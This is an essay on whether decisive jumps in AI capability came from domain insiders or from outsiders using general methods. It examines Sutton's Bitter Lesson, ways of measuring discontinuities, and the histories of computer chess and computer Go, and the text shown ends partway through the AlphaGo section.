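# Do decisive jumps in AI capability come from domain insiders or from outsiders with general methods?

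## What counts as an insider, a general method and a decisive jump

Several times since the 1990s, an artificial intelligence (AI) system has overtaken decades of specialist work within a few years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and similar jumps followed in Go, speech recognition, machine translation and protein structure prediction, where DeepMind's AlphaFold outperformed the established methods. In the usual account, the winners were outsiders who knew little about the domain but had a general method and a great deal of computing power. If that account is right, the next jump will probably come from a general AI laboratory, and a government that wants early warning of an advance in cryptography gains little by watching cryptographers. If it is wrong, specialists still matter, and it is useful to know which of them have changed employer.

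This account is based on Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and reward. Looking back over seven decades of AI research, he concludes that general methods able to exploit more computation are "ultimately the most effective", far ahead of the alternatives.

### What Sutton claimed

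The argument depends on the falling price of computation. A researcher with a project to finish treats the available computing power as fixed, so the way to get better results is to build in what people know about the domain, such as principles of good chess, the phonemes of a language, or the workings of the vocal tract. This helps for a while. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, computing becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use the extra computation overtake those that cannot.

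Sutton names search and learning as two families of method that can use more computation. In search, a program works through possible moves or solutions and compares where they lead. In learning, a program adjusts itself using data or experience. Most of the learning in recent cases uses neural networks, which are large webs of simple arithmetic units. Training changes the strengths of the connections between these units, example after example, until the network produces the right outputs.

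The essay has four main examples. Most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods based on human understanding of the game, but deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov with little of that understanding. Go followed a similar course some twenty years later, with the added help of self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself. In speech recognition, statistical models beat hand-built linguistic knowledge in a competition sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Vision researchers began with programs that looked for edges and simple solids, and later replaced them with neural networks that assume very little about what an image contains.

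Sutton offers evidence that general methods win, but he makes no claim about outsiders. Both the winners and the losers in his examples are AI researchers. He does not ask where the builders of the winning systems had trained, how long they had worked on the problem or who paid them. He writes of researchers learning the lesson belatedly, which suggests existing researchers changing their methods at least as much as outsiders replacing them. His argument would hold even if every winning system had come from people who spent twenty years on one problem and then switched to search or learning.

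Even there he has critics. *Does it appear "building in how we think" works* (2021), by the panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, sets his essay beside a reply from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that AI's successes had all "required substantial amounts of human ingenuity". The panel also describes how Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general-purpose problem solvers in the 1960s and 1970s, but expert systems, programs full of hand-coded specialist rules, easily surpassed these solvers in the 1980s. General methods came out ahead in the 2010s, once researchers had bigger data sets and faster processors.

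That history is compatible with Sutton's "ultimately", but a forecaster who bet on the general method too soon would have been wrong for decades. The panel made the opposite mistake in 2021, when it suggested that the dominance of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, might be ending. It has not ended. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next seventy years.

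### Whose knowledge goes in

Anna Rogers (2026) identifies at least two ways to read the essay in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*. The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Rogers doubts that many researchers in language processing are committed to the hard reading, and asks whether large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text) support even the soft one.

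Sutton's essay covers the human knowledge that builders put into a system by hand, but not the knowledge already present in the training data. This omission matters little for games, because a Go program can generate as many games as its computing time allows, and every game ends in a definite result. But people had to write the text that language models learn from, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. So Rogers concludes that scaling up language models increased their dependence on human knowledge. Synthetic text, which a model writes for other models to learn from, only partly reduces this dependence. It can add examples of a form, such as summaries or questions with answers, but Rogers thinks the facts and linguistic patterns still have to come from people.

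Part of the evidence concerns benchmarks, the fixed tests or contests used to score competing systems. Developers choose training data to do well on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. Another piece of evidence is that OpenAI had privileged access to data from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, when it reported results there. This evidence is weaker because it shows that a leading company wanted the data, but not that its score depended on having them. Rogers also notes a report that Google's Gemini 3 later did better without such access.

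Sutton concedes much of this point. He told Patel that language models are a means of using massive computation and also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. He considered mathematics different and closer to planning, because a program can have the goal of finding a proof. Where a machine can check the answer, feedback no longer depends on what people have written down, so Rogers's argument is somewhat weaker.

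In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept the bitter lesson but distinguish domain knowledge from domain specialisation. They argue that as computing power grows, the builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. Their example is AlphaFold, a specialised model trained for a single domain. Its success therefore gives no direct support to the idea that a general-purpose model, trained for many tasks at once, would have done as well. Somebody also has to choose the data, the target and the test for a specialised model, and domain experts are obvious candidates, even if none of them writes rules for the model.

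### Four questions to ask of each case

The claim that outsiders with general methods beat specialists combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false. The same four questions apply to each case below, from chess to cryptography.

1. Where did the method come from? A general method works in many domains and improves with more computation or data. A domain-specific method depends on rules or features that people who know the domain have written. The origin of the training data belongs under this question too.
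2. What had the team members worked on? A domain insider has put years into the problem before the jump, and a domain outsider has spent those years elsewhere. A mixed team combines insiders with specialists in a general method.
3. Who employed and funded them? An organisation that begins work where others are already established is an entrant, whoever it hires.
4. How did their resources compare with those of the incumbents? This covers staff, money and data, and above all training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations.

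Whether a team counts as insiders depends heavily on the question used to decide it, as an invented example shows. A video-game company sets five people to work on reading damaged cuneiform tablets. Two are Assyriologists hired from a museum, where each had spent fifteen years studying the tablets. The other three are engineers who used to build speech recognisers. The team takes a neural network that somebody else designed for translation, trains it on 40,000 transcriptions that museum scholars made over a century, and spends a hundred times the computing budget of any university group. Three years later, its program reads tablets that nobody had been able to read.

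A newspaper can report that a games company has beaten the Assyriologists, and the museum can reply that two of its former curators solved the problem with the museum's own transcriptions. Both statements are true, because the employer is an outsider, the team is mixed, the method is general and borrowed, and the data come entirely from inside the field. The university groups can also fairly object that they might have got there first using the same network if they had had the same budget, in which case the explanation would be money rather than anybody's background.

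Outsiders become insiders if a project lasts long enough. The speech engineers knew nothing about cuneiform when they arrived, but they had worked on it for three years by the day of the jump. A long project therefore needs two entries, one for what its members had done on arrival and one for what they had done by the end. Who counts as an insider also depends on how broadly the domain is defined. A specialist in medieval handwriting is an outsider if the domain is cuneiform and an insider if it is damaged writing. There may be no correct breadth, but whoever judges the case should choose one before looking at who won, because otherwise it is easy to draw the boundary to suit a favoured theory.

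### Measuring a jump

A decisive jump is an advance after which the earlier leading approach is no longer competitive. A discontinuity, by contrast, is a jump measured against the earlier trend, in years of progress at the previous rate. Most evidence on how often discontinuities occur comes from AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for them.

The procedure is simple, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets it out. The researchers pick a metric and collect its past record values. They judge whether the trend so far looks linear or exponential, and over what period. They then take the average yearly progress between the first and last points of that period (they do not fit a line through all of them) and work out how many years of such progress the new advance contains. Finally they subtract the years that actually went by.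 For a linear trend:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / yearly rate − years elapsed

In the group's example, a metric has been rising by two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because of this subtraction, the method finds no discontinuity when a field stagnates for a century and then makes all the expected progress in one step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also excludes the first step up from zero. The first scooter of a given brand, for example, represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, which is uninformative. The same applies to the first program to perform a task, unless earlier programs had already scored on a broader measure.

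AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) studied technologies in general and found ten events that produced a large, robust discontinuity, meaning a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one metric. These include the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust discontinuities. A discontinuity counts as robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. Of the 38 trends the group examined, 12 had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat this share as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology as a whole.

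Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity can depend on the metric and on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons were some seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found, on weak evidence, no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six that came closer to tracking a product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, averaged 0.3, none of them large. A jump in a side feature therefore deserves less weight than a jump in what the field was trying to achieve.

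AI benchmarks have the same problem and a second one, which is that correct calculations on different scales can give different sizes for the same jump. Suppose the best programs in a yearly image-labelling contest mislabel 20, 18 and then 16 per cent of the images, and the next winner mislabels 8 per cent. That winner is three years ahead of the trend in percentage points, about five years ahead by the logarithm of the error rate, and nine years ahead in images per mistake (5 at the start, 6.25 before the jump and 12.5 after it).

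Current measurements of AI involve these choices too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used four metrics to test whether capabilities had accelerated. One was the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and the group took its logarithm to get a roughly straight line. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that merges many benchmarks, but behind it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. How large a jump looks also depends on the baseline. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the merged index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without the newer step-by-step reasoning. A seven-point gain is therefore six months of progress at the faster rate and fourteen months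 at the slower one.

For games the usual scale is the Elo rating, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. The formula, as in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, is

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

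A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of about 0.76. *Aggregating Elo Ratings* (2026) calculates that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Expected scores depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding the same number to everyone's rating doesn't change them. Ratings from two separate pools of players aren't comparable until members of the two pools have played each other.

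A jump can also be decisive without being a large discontinuity. If the best chess program has been gaining 50 Elo points a year, and a rival appears one year later with a lead of 250, the discontinuity is four years. AI Impacts counts only discontinuities of at least ten years. Yet the old champion would average only about 19 points in a hundred games against the rival, and few people would go on developing it. The record of real chess programs is similar. Using the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. One advance, in 2007, was a discontinuity of slightly over five years.

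Image recognition is a similar case. The group found that AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend on each of three scales, though the trend came from only two years of earlier contest results. Even so, neural networks replaced the older vision methods, which is the change Sutton cites.

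## Chess: chip designers, grandmasters and self-taught programs

In the mid-1980s, two groups in the same department at Carnegie Mellon University were building rival chess machines. Their contest is about the closest thing in this history to an experiment on insiders and outsiders. Hans Berliner, a former world champion at correspondence chess (chess by post), led the team that built HiTech. Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student from Taiwan who had come to learn chip design, started the rival line with ChipTest, which led to Deep Thought and then IBM's Deep Blue. In his 1998 slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu described his actual knowledge of the game as "close to nothing".

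Hsu's line of chess machines, unlike Berliner's, went on to beat the world champion. The details make this weaker evidence for outsiders than it sounds.

### Two machines in one department

Hsu had planned a thesis on a printer controller that could handle Chinese characters. In 1985 Berliner asked him to spend a few months on the circuits HiTech would use to judge positions. HiTech used one chip for each of the board's 64 squares, which Hsu thought wasteful. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), he recalls rereading a paper on Belle, a Bell Labs machine that played at the level of a US national master. He saw how to fit Belle's move generator, the part that lists the legal moves, onto a single chip. He told Berliner this in a note, which led to a quarrel. Hsu's adviser told him to write the idea up properly, and while doing so he decided to build the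 machine himself.

Hsu contributed the chip engineering, while the chess design came from insiders. He told the Computer History Museum that his chip was architecturally "almost identical to Belle", which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built. Belle searched about 160,000 positions a second, and the new chip could in theory search two million. *Grand Challenge in Chip Design* (Case, 2003), a review of Hsu's memoir, reports that ChipTest finished with an even score at the main American computer chess championship in 1986 and won it in 1987 without losing a game.

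In 1988 both Carnegie Mellon machines beat grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess. HiTech beat Arnold Denker and Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, according to the Computer History Museum's *Embedding Software in Hardware*. Deep Thought's win was more impressive, because Larsen was still a strong competitor and Denker was well past his best. The two groups played many practice games against each other, but Berliner asked Hsu's group to keep the results private, and Hsu was still doing so in 2005.

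Murray Campbell worked on both HiTech and Hsu's machines, which makes it harder to treat their rivalry as a test of insiders against outsiders. He had won the Alberta provincial championship and written a master's thesis on searching chess positions with parallel computers before he came to Carnegie Mellon to take his doctorate under Berliner. He helped to program HiTech and then joined Hsu's team, which therefore had a chess insider almost from the start. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), he says he was probably the only person on both teams. Through him, some of the search improvements from ChipTest and Deep Thought reached HiTech, and the teams also shared ideas about judging positions. Campbell thinks Hsu's machines pulled ahead because HiTech's design was harder to parallelise and expand.

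### Search, evaluation and the value of speed

Both machines had the same two parts, which Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function gives each position at the end of the search a number. In the traditional form, the evaluation is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

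Each f is a feature that somebody has chosen, such as an extra pawn or an exposed king, and each w is its weight. If White is a pawn up (worth 1.0), has both bishops (0.5) and has an exposed king (−0.7), the score is +0.8 pawns.

Alpha-beta search finds the best move without scoring every position. Say White can choose move A or move B, and Black has three replies to each. The program looks at A first, and the three replies score +3, +5 and +4 for White. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth +3. The first reply to B scores +1. Black can always choose that reply, so B is worth at most +1, and the program drops it without scoring the other two. It has scored four of the six positions and chosen the same move as a full search would. If it had started with B, it would have had to score all six. Good guesses about which moves to try first therefore save a lot of work,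 and chess programmers have put much of their knowledge into those guesses. Campbell made this point when his interviewer suggested that evaluation was the knowledge half of the program and search the computation half.

Faster machines let a chess program search deeper, and programmers had measured how much this improved its play. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, describes how Thompson made versions of Belle that searched to different depths play one another. Each extra level added about 200 Elo points for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Searching one level deeper takes roughly six times the speed. Hsu and his office mate estimated that Belle was about 800 points below the world champion. At 200 points per level, closing that gap would take four more levels, or about 1,300 times the speed (6⁴ = 1,296). The resulting plan, which Hsu (1999) gives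 in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* as one of his original goals, was to see what happened when a Belle-class machine ran about a thousand times faster.

This was a bet on a general method that came from within computer chess. In the 1970s David Slate and Larry Atkin removed their program's rules for discarding unpromising moves, had it search every move, and found that it played better. Their Chess 4 programs became the model for Belle and, by Hsu's account, for every chess machine that followed.

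### What the team added before 1997

Deep Thought's win over Larsen helped catch IBM's attention. Peter Brown, an IBM employee who was doing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, told his managers about the project, and in 1989 the company hired the team. IBM supported the work for seven years, which Campbell considered unusual for a project that brought in no direct revenue.

By then, speed alone no longer seemed enough. Deep Thought could compete with grandmasters in a tournament, where each opponent met it once, but in a long match a strong player could find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. For Deep Blue, Hsu made chip speed secondary and aimed to include every evaluation term in the chess books, along with terms for each known weakness of computers.

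Deep Blue still lost its first match against Garry Kasparov, in 1996, though it won a game. The team had received its working chips only three weeks beforehand and had made little use of grandmasters. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that the defeat showed the machine "just didn't have enough chess knowledge".

To prepare for the 1997 rematch, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine every day, taking back moves until he found a way to make it go wrong. Beginners' books recommend putting a rook on an open file, a column of the board with no pawns on it, and a second rook behind it if possible. But the opponent does the same, the rooks are exchanged, and the file is worth nothing. Benjamin explained that it can be better to line up the pieces behind a file that is still closed and open it at the best moment. Hsu was redesigning the chip at the time and built in a bonus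 for this option. In the second game of the rematch, Deep Blue lined up its pieces behind such a file, and Kasparov had to spend the game defending.

The machine that won the rematch 3.5–2.5 had 480 of Hsu's chips and searched about 200 million positions a second. Hsu put the number of evaluation terms at about 3,000, and Campbell thought the chip could recognise perhaps 8,000 patterns. Campbell spent most of his time working out why the machine had played moves that Benjamin found suspicious, a few of which turned out to be good.

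That fits badly with Sutton's account, in which deep search won with little human understanding of chess. But Hsu's testimony isn't conclusive, because the team also revised the chip and tested the system much more thoroughly between the matches, and nobody can say how many of the extra points came from Benjamin. Hsu also conceded in 2005 that a machine might beat Kasparov without so much built-in knowledge, since human players were by then struggling against programs that relied mostly on deep search.

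Case counts 28 person-years of work on Deep Blue: twelve by Hsu, nine by Campbell and seven by Joe Hoane of IBM, with chess experts in supporting roles. Hsu was an outsider when he designed his first chess chip, but by 1997 he had been designing chess machines for twelve years.

### A steady trend, and who wrote Rybka

The Swedish rating list, the best long record of computer chess, leaves out Deep Blue because the list covers only software tested on standard computers, and Deep Blue was mostly special hardware. AI Impacts used the list to study progress between 1984 and 2018 and found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. Campbell described Deep Blue as an outlier, several years ahead of ordinary machines in speed. The AI Impacts finding is therefore good evidence about the programs people could buy or download, but little evidence about Deep Blue, the most famous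 jump in the field.

Grace puts the average improvement at about 50 Elo points a year over four decades and attributes roughly half of it to faster hardware, though the estimates behind that split vary widely. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* identifies one irregularity, a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. The five-year jump that the group's wider survey dates to 2007 is probably the same one. The Swedish testers moved to a faster computer with four times as many processor cores, which raised the average program by 120 points, at the same time as a new version of the program Rybka, Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace found that two other rating lists also jumped at about that time without changing their hardware, so part of the gain must have come from Rybka 3.

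Vasik Rajlich, a programmer and International Master (one rank below grandmaster), wrote Rybka, a conventional program with alpha-beta search and a handwritten evaluation. The largest irregularity in more than thirty years of ratings was thus due in part to a new test computer and in part to an insider who was expert in both programming and chess.

Insiders also built the engines that followed Rybka. *Leela Chess Zero*, a history of chess engines on Chess.com, lists Houdini and Komodo as its successors, followed by Stockfish. Komodo's developer, Larry Kaufman, was a grandmaster who coded a large amount of chess knowledge into it. Houdini's author, Robert Houdart, credited much of its strength to ideas from open-source engines, whose code anyone can read. Stockfish, also open-source, is now maintained by volunteers. Its *About* page traces it to 2008, when Marco Costalba took over the code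 of Tord Romstad's earlier engine Glaurung.

### AlphaZero

The serious challenge from outside came in December 2017, when the AI company DeepMind described its program AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess. DeepMind had developed the approach for its Go program, AlphaGo Zero, and applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with almost the same settings.

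AlphaZero replaces the handwritten evaluation with a neural network that takes in a position and produces two things, a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result. These guide a Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method from computer Go, which spends its time on the moves that look promising. The program plays against itself, and after each game training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

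loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. If it predicted 0.4 and the side to move won, the first term is 0.36. In the second term, p(a) is the probability that the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to that move. This term shrinks as the network learns to suggest, without searching, the moves that the search found. The next search starts from better suggestions and finds better moves, which the network learns in turn. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large.

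DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips made for neural networks, to generate the games, and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, but four hours on 5,064 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one chip. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) made this point against the claim of parity. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

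Chess programmers objected to the conditions. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers quoted Romstad's objections. Each program had one minute for every move, although Stockfish's developers had worked hard on making it spend more time on the moves that needed it. The version of Stockfish was a year old, ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. AlphaZero ran on hardware that nobody outside Google could buy. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", though he was excited by the arrival of a second, very different kind of superhuman program.

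DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new match of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus fifteen seconds a move. Stockfish managed its own time and ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the leading engine championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong library of opening moves, and it won with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The objection about hardware during play also became much weaker, because each of AlphaZero's four TPUs was roughly as fast as a high-end graphics card on general sale, but the objection about the cost of training remained.

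AlphaZero scored 574.5 points out of 1,000 in the better-run match, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.5745/0.4255), or about 52 points. The lopsided first match gives a lead of about 100. At the old rate of 50 points a year, the 52-point lead represents about one year of progress, and there is no discontinuity after subtracting the time since that version of Stockfish won its championship in 2016. This probably understates the difference, since draws compress the Elo scale at this level, and AlphaZero won 96 per cent of the 161 games that had a winner. Even so, the outsiders' lead over the best conventional engine was far less than the decades of progress that the newspaper version of the story suggests.

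The AlphaZero team had closer ties to chess than its method did. Matthew Lai, one of the four people who implemented AlphaZero, had written his 2015 master's thesis on a chess program that learned by deep reinforcement learning. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head and a co-author, had been a chess master as a boy. But the team left chess knowledge out of the program, and in this respect AlphaZero supports Sutton's argument much more clearly than Deep Blue does.

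### The specialists take it over

Romstad had worried that hobbyists would never be able to afford such training, but suggested that a network of volunteers' computers might make it possible. His Stockfish co-author Gary Linscott, who had also built that engine's testing system, started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's principles. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Linscott adapted it from Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Go program Leela Zero and distributed the training across many machines. The method came from DeepMind's publications. In *Alphazero news*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, a member of the AlphaZero team offered to clear up confusion about the published pseudocode and hoped that Leela would soon catch up.

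Neural networks also came to chess through computer shogi. In 2018 Yu Nasu designed a type of small evaluation network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), and shogi programmers combined it with a search based on Stockfish's. Hisayori Noda then brought NNUE to chess, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*.

The network's trick is to avoid repeating work. Its inputs record which pieces stand on which squares, and its first layer adds up a set of weights for each piece present. When a knight moves from f3 to g5, nearly all of that sum stays the same, so the program subtracts the weights for a knight on f3 and adds those for a knight on g5:

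new sum = old sum − w(knight on f3) + w(knight on g5)

The program usually recalculates only the small layers after this sum, though some king moves force it to rebuild the sum as well. An ordinary processor can therefore evaluate positions fast enough for alpha-beta search, whereas the larger networks in AlphaZero and Leela need graphics cards or TPUs.

Stockfish adopted NNUE in version 12, in 2020. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports an estimated gain of 130 Elo over version 11. If taken at face value, that is more than two and a half years of progress at the old rate and larger than AlphaZero's lead in either of its matches, though the test conditions differ too much for an exact comparison. The specialists achieved this less than three years after AlphaZero was announced, and they kept their own search and replaced only their evaluation.

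That makes AlphaZero a decisive jump for one half of the old approach, the handwritten evaluation. Stockfish's developers later removed theirs entirely, and other engines did the same. *Evolution of a Chess Fish*, an explainer on Chess.com, says that Stockfish and Leela had been so far ahead that rival developers had given up trying to catch them, and lists Dragon (the new Komodo), Scorpio and RubiChess among the engines that then adopted NNUE. The other half, alpha-beta search, survived even though AlphaZero had seemed to make it obsolete.

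Stockfish's developers still describe it in 2026 as one of the strongest engines in the world. It combines alpha-beta search, decades of programmers' refinements to that search, and an NNUE network trained partly on data from Leela. Leela, its established rival, uses a much larger network and a tree search like AlphaZero's. Both are open-source projects run by chess programmers, and DeepMind never released AlphaZero to the public.

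## Go: computer-Go specialists inside a general AI laboratory

AlphaZero's tree search came to chess from computer Go, where the usual chess methods had failed for more than thirty years. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A player has about 200 legal moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, so alpha-beta search cannot get many moves ahead. Handwritten evaluation doesn't help much, because a player with less territory often has the better strategic position. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012), a review by several inventors of the newer methods, rates the best handwritten evaluations at beginner level.

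Computer Go then made two jumps. Monte Carlo tree search took programs from weak to strong amateur play after 2006, and DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed the best professionals in 2015–16. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had worked on both.

### Random games and a growing tree

Go programmers of the 1990s divided the board into groups and local fights, judged each one with hand-coded knowledge, and combined the judgements. Bruno Bouzy, who wrote one such program, lists the problems with this approach in his slides *Monte-Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) for Computer Go*: the local fights affected one another, the knowledge had gaps, and the programs were hard to maintain.

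Monte Carlo evaluation needs only the rules of the game. The program plays random games from a position to the end and counts the wins. If it wins nine of ten random games after one move and four of ten after another, it rates the first higher. But if the opponent has a single winning reply among many bad ones, random play will usually miss it, and a losing move will score well. Monte Carlo tree search deals with this by recording the results and playing more games through the moves and replies that have done best so far.

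For example, a program might have simulated ten games from a position with three possible moves, winning 3 of 5 with move A, 1 of 3 with B and 1 of 2 with C. It now repeats four steps.

1. Descent. The program gives each move a score and follows the highest. In the variant called UCT (upper confidence bounds on trees), the score is wins/games + c × √(ln(all games)/games), where "games" counts those that began with that move. With c set to 1, A scores 1.28, B 1.21 and C 1.57. The program follows C, which it has tried least. If the tree already holds replies to C, the program chooses among them in the same way, from the opponent's side.
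2. Roll-out. Where the tree ends, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. Update. Say the program wins. C's record becomes 2 of 3, and the record of the whole position goes from 5 of 10 to 6 of 11.
4. Growth. The program adds the first new position from the roll-out to the tree, with its own record.

C now scores 1.56 and A 1.29, so the next game goes through C again. If the roll-out had ended in a loss, C would have dropped to 1.23 and the program would have tried A next.

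### From a model of Go players to Crazy Stone

The idea of playing Go by random simulation first came from outside the field. Bernd Brügmann described it in a 1993 report for the Max Planck Institute of Physics, but Coulom (2009) writes in *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go* that nobody took it seriously.

Bouzy, by contrast, was a computer-Go insider. He wrote his thesis on modelling how Go players think, between 1991 and 1995, and then spent years on Indigo, a program full of Go knowledge. His *Backward history of Indigo* describes how he and Bernard Helmstetter built two Monte Carlo programs in 2003 with very little Go knowledge. These played as well as Indigo on the small 9×9 board, which he found "somewhat amazing". But the results were disappointing when they added a search tree two moves deep.

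Rémi Coulom, who made the combination work, had a more mixed background. He wrote his first chess program at 18 (ChessBase match report, 2016). His doctorate, *Reinforcement Learning Using Neural Networks, with Applications to Motor Control* (2002), was about teaching a simulated robot to swim. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the 2006 paper on his program Crazy Stone, Coulom thanks Bouzy and Guillaume Chaslot for introducing him to Monte Carlo Go. Bouzy's search permanently discarded moves that looked weak, whereas Crazy Stone only tried them less often, so a move with poor early results could still be chosen.

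Crazy Stone won 61 per cent of its games against Indigo, but at most 36 per cent against GNU Go, a conventional program. Its author, Coulom, doubted that searching the whole board at once would work at the full 19×19 size. A year later MoGo, a program that searched this way, won the 19×19 Go tournament at the Computer Olympiad.

MoGo used UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári had presented at a machine-learning conference in 2006. UCT's scoring rule comes from the mathematics of bandit problems, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines without spending too many coins on the others. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, given enough games, the search settles on the best move. Sylvain Gelly, Yizao Wang, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud built MoGo in France, and Gelly wrote his 2007 doctorate on reinforcement learning applied to Go. Silver then worked with him on ways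 for the program to learn from fewer games. Gelly and Silver report in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that, with these additions, MoGo became the first program to reach master level on the 9×9 board.

The general method needed little Go knowledge at first, but its users soon added some. MoGo used hand-designed patterns to select candidate moves in its roll-outs. Bouzy measured the value of such knowledge by playing a Monte Carlo program with simple Go knowledge in its roll-outs against one whose roll-outs were purely random. The program with Go knowledge won 68 per cent of games on the 9×9 board and 98 per cent on the full board.

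Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upwards, and each rank is worth about one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player. Before 2006, the best programs were ranked 6 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server. By 2012 the program Zen had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher. I count this jump as decisive because Bouzy reported that every Go program had come to use Monte Carlo tree search. The jump was the work of a Go modeller, a chess programmer who had studied robots, and machine-learning researchers, most of them at universities or public institutes.

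### AlphaGo's two networks

Progress then slowed. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that between 2012 and 2015 the best programs still needed about four handicap stones against top professionals. In December 2014 two teams separately trained deep neural networks to predict experts' moves. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reached 41 to 44 per cent accuracy, and DeepMind's team, publishing ten days later, reached 55 per cent.

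AlphaGo grew out of the DeepMind work. It used a policy network to give each move a probability and a separate value network to predict the result, two tasks that AlphaZero later gave to a single network. The policy network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters all over the board, so it could recognise a shape wherever it occurred. Silver, Huang and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on the Go server KGS, and it learned to predict 57 per cent of the players' moves. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made moves that led to wins more likely. This copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.

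The team first trained the value network on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. The two errors were now almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

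During a game, the policy network tells the tree search where to look. Each move's score is its average result so far plus a bonus:

bonus = c × probability × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

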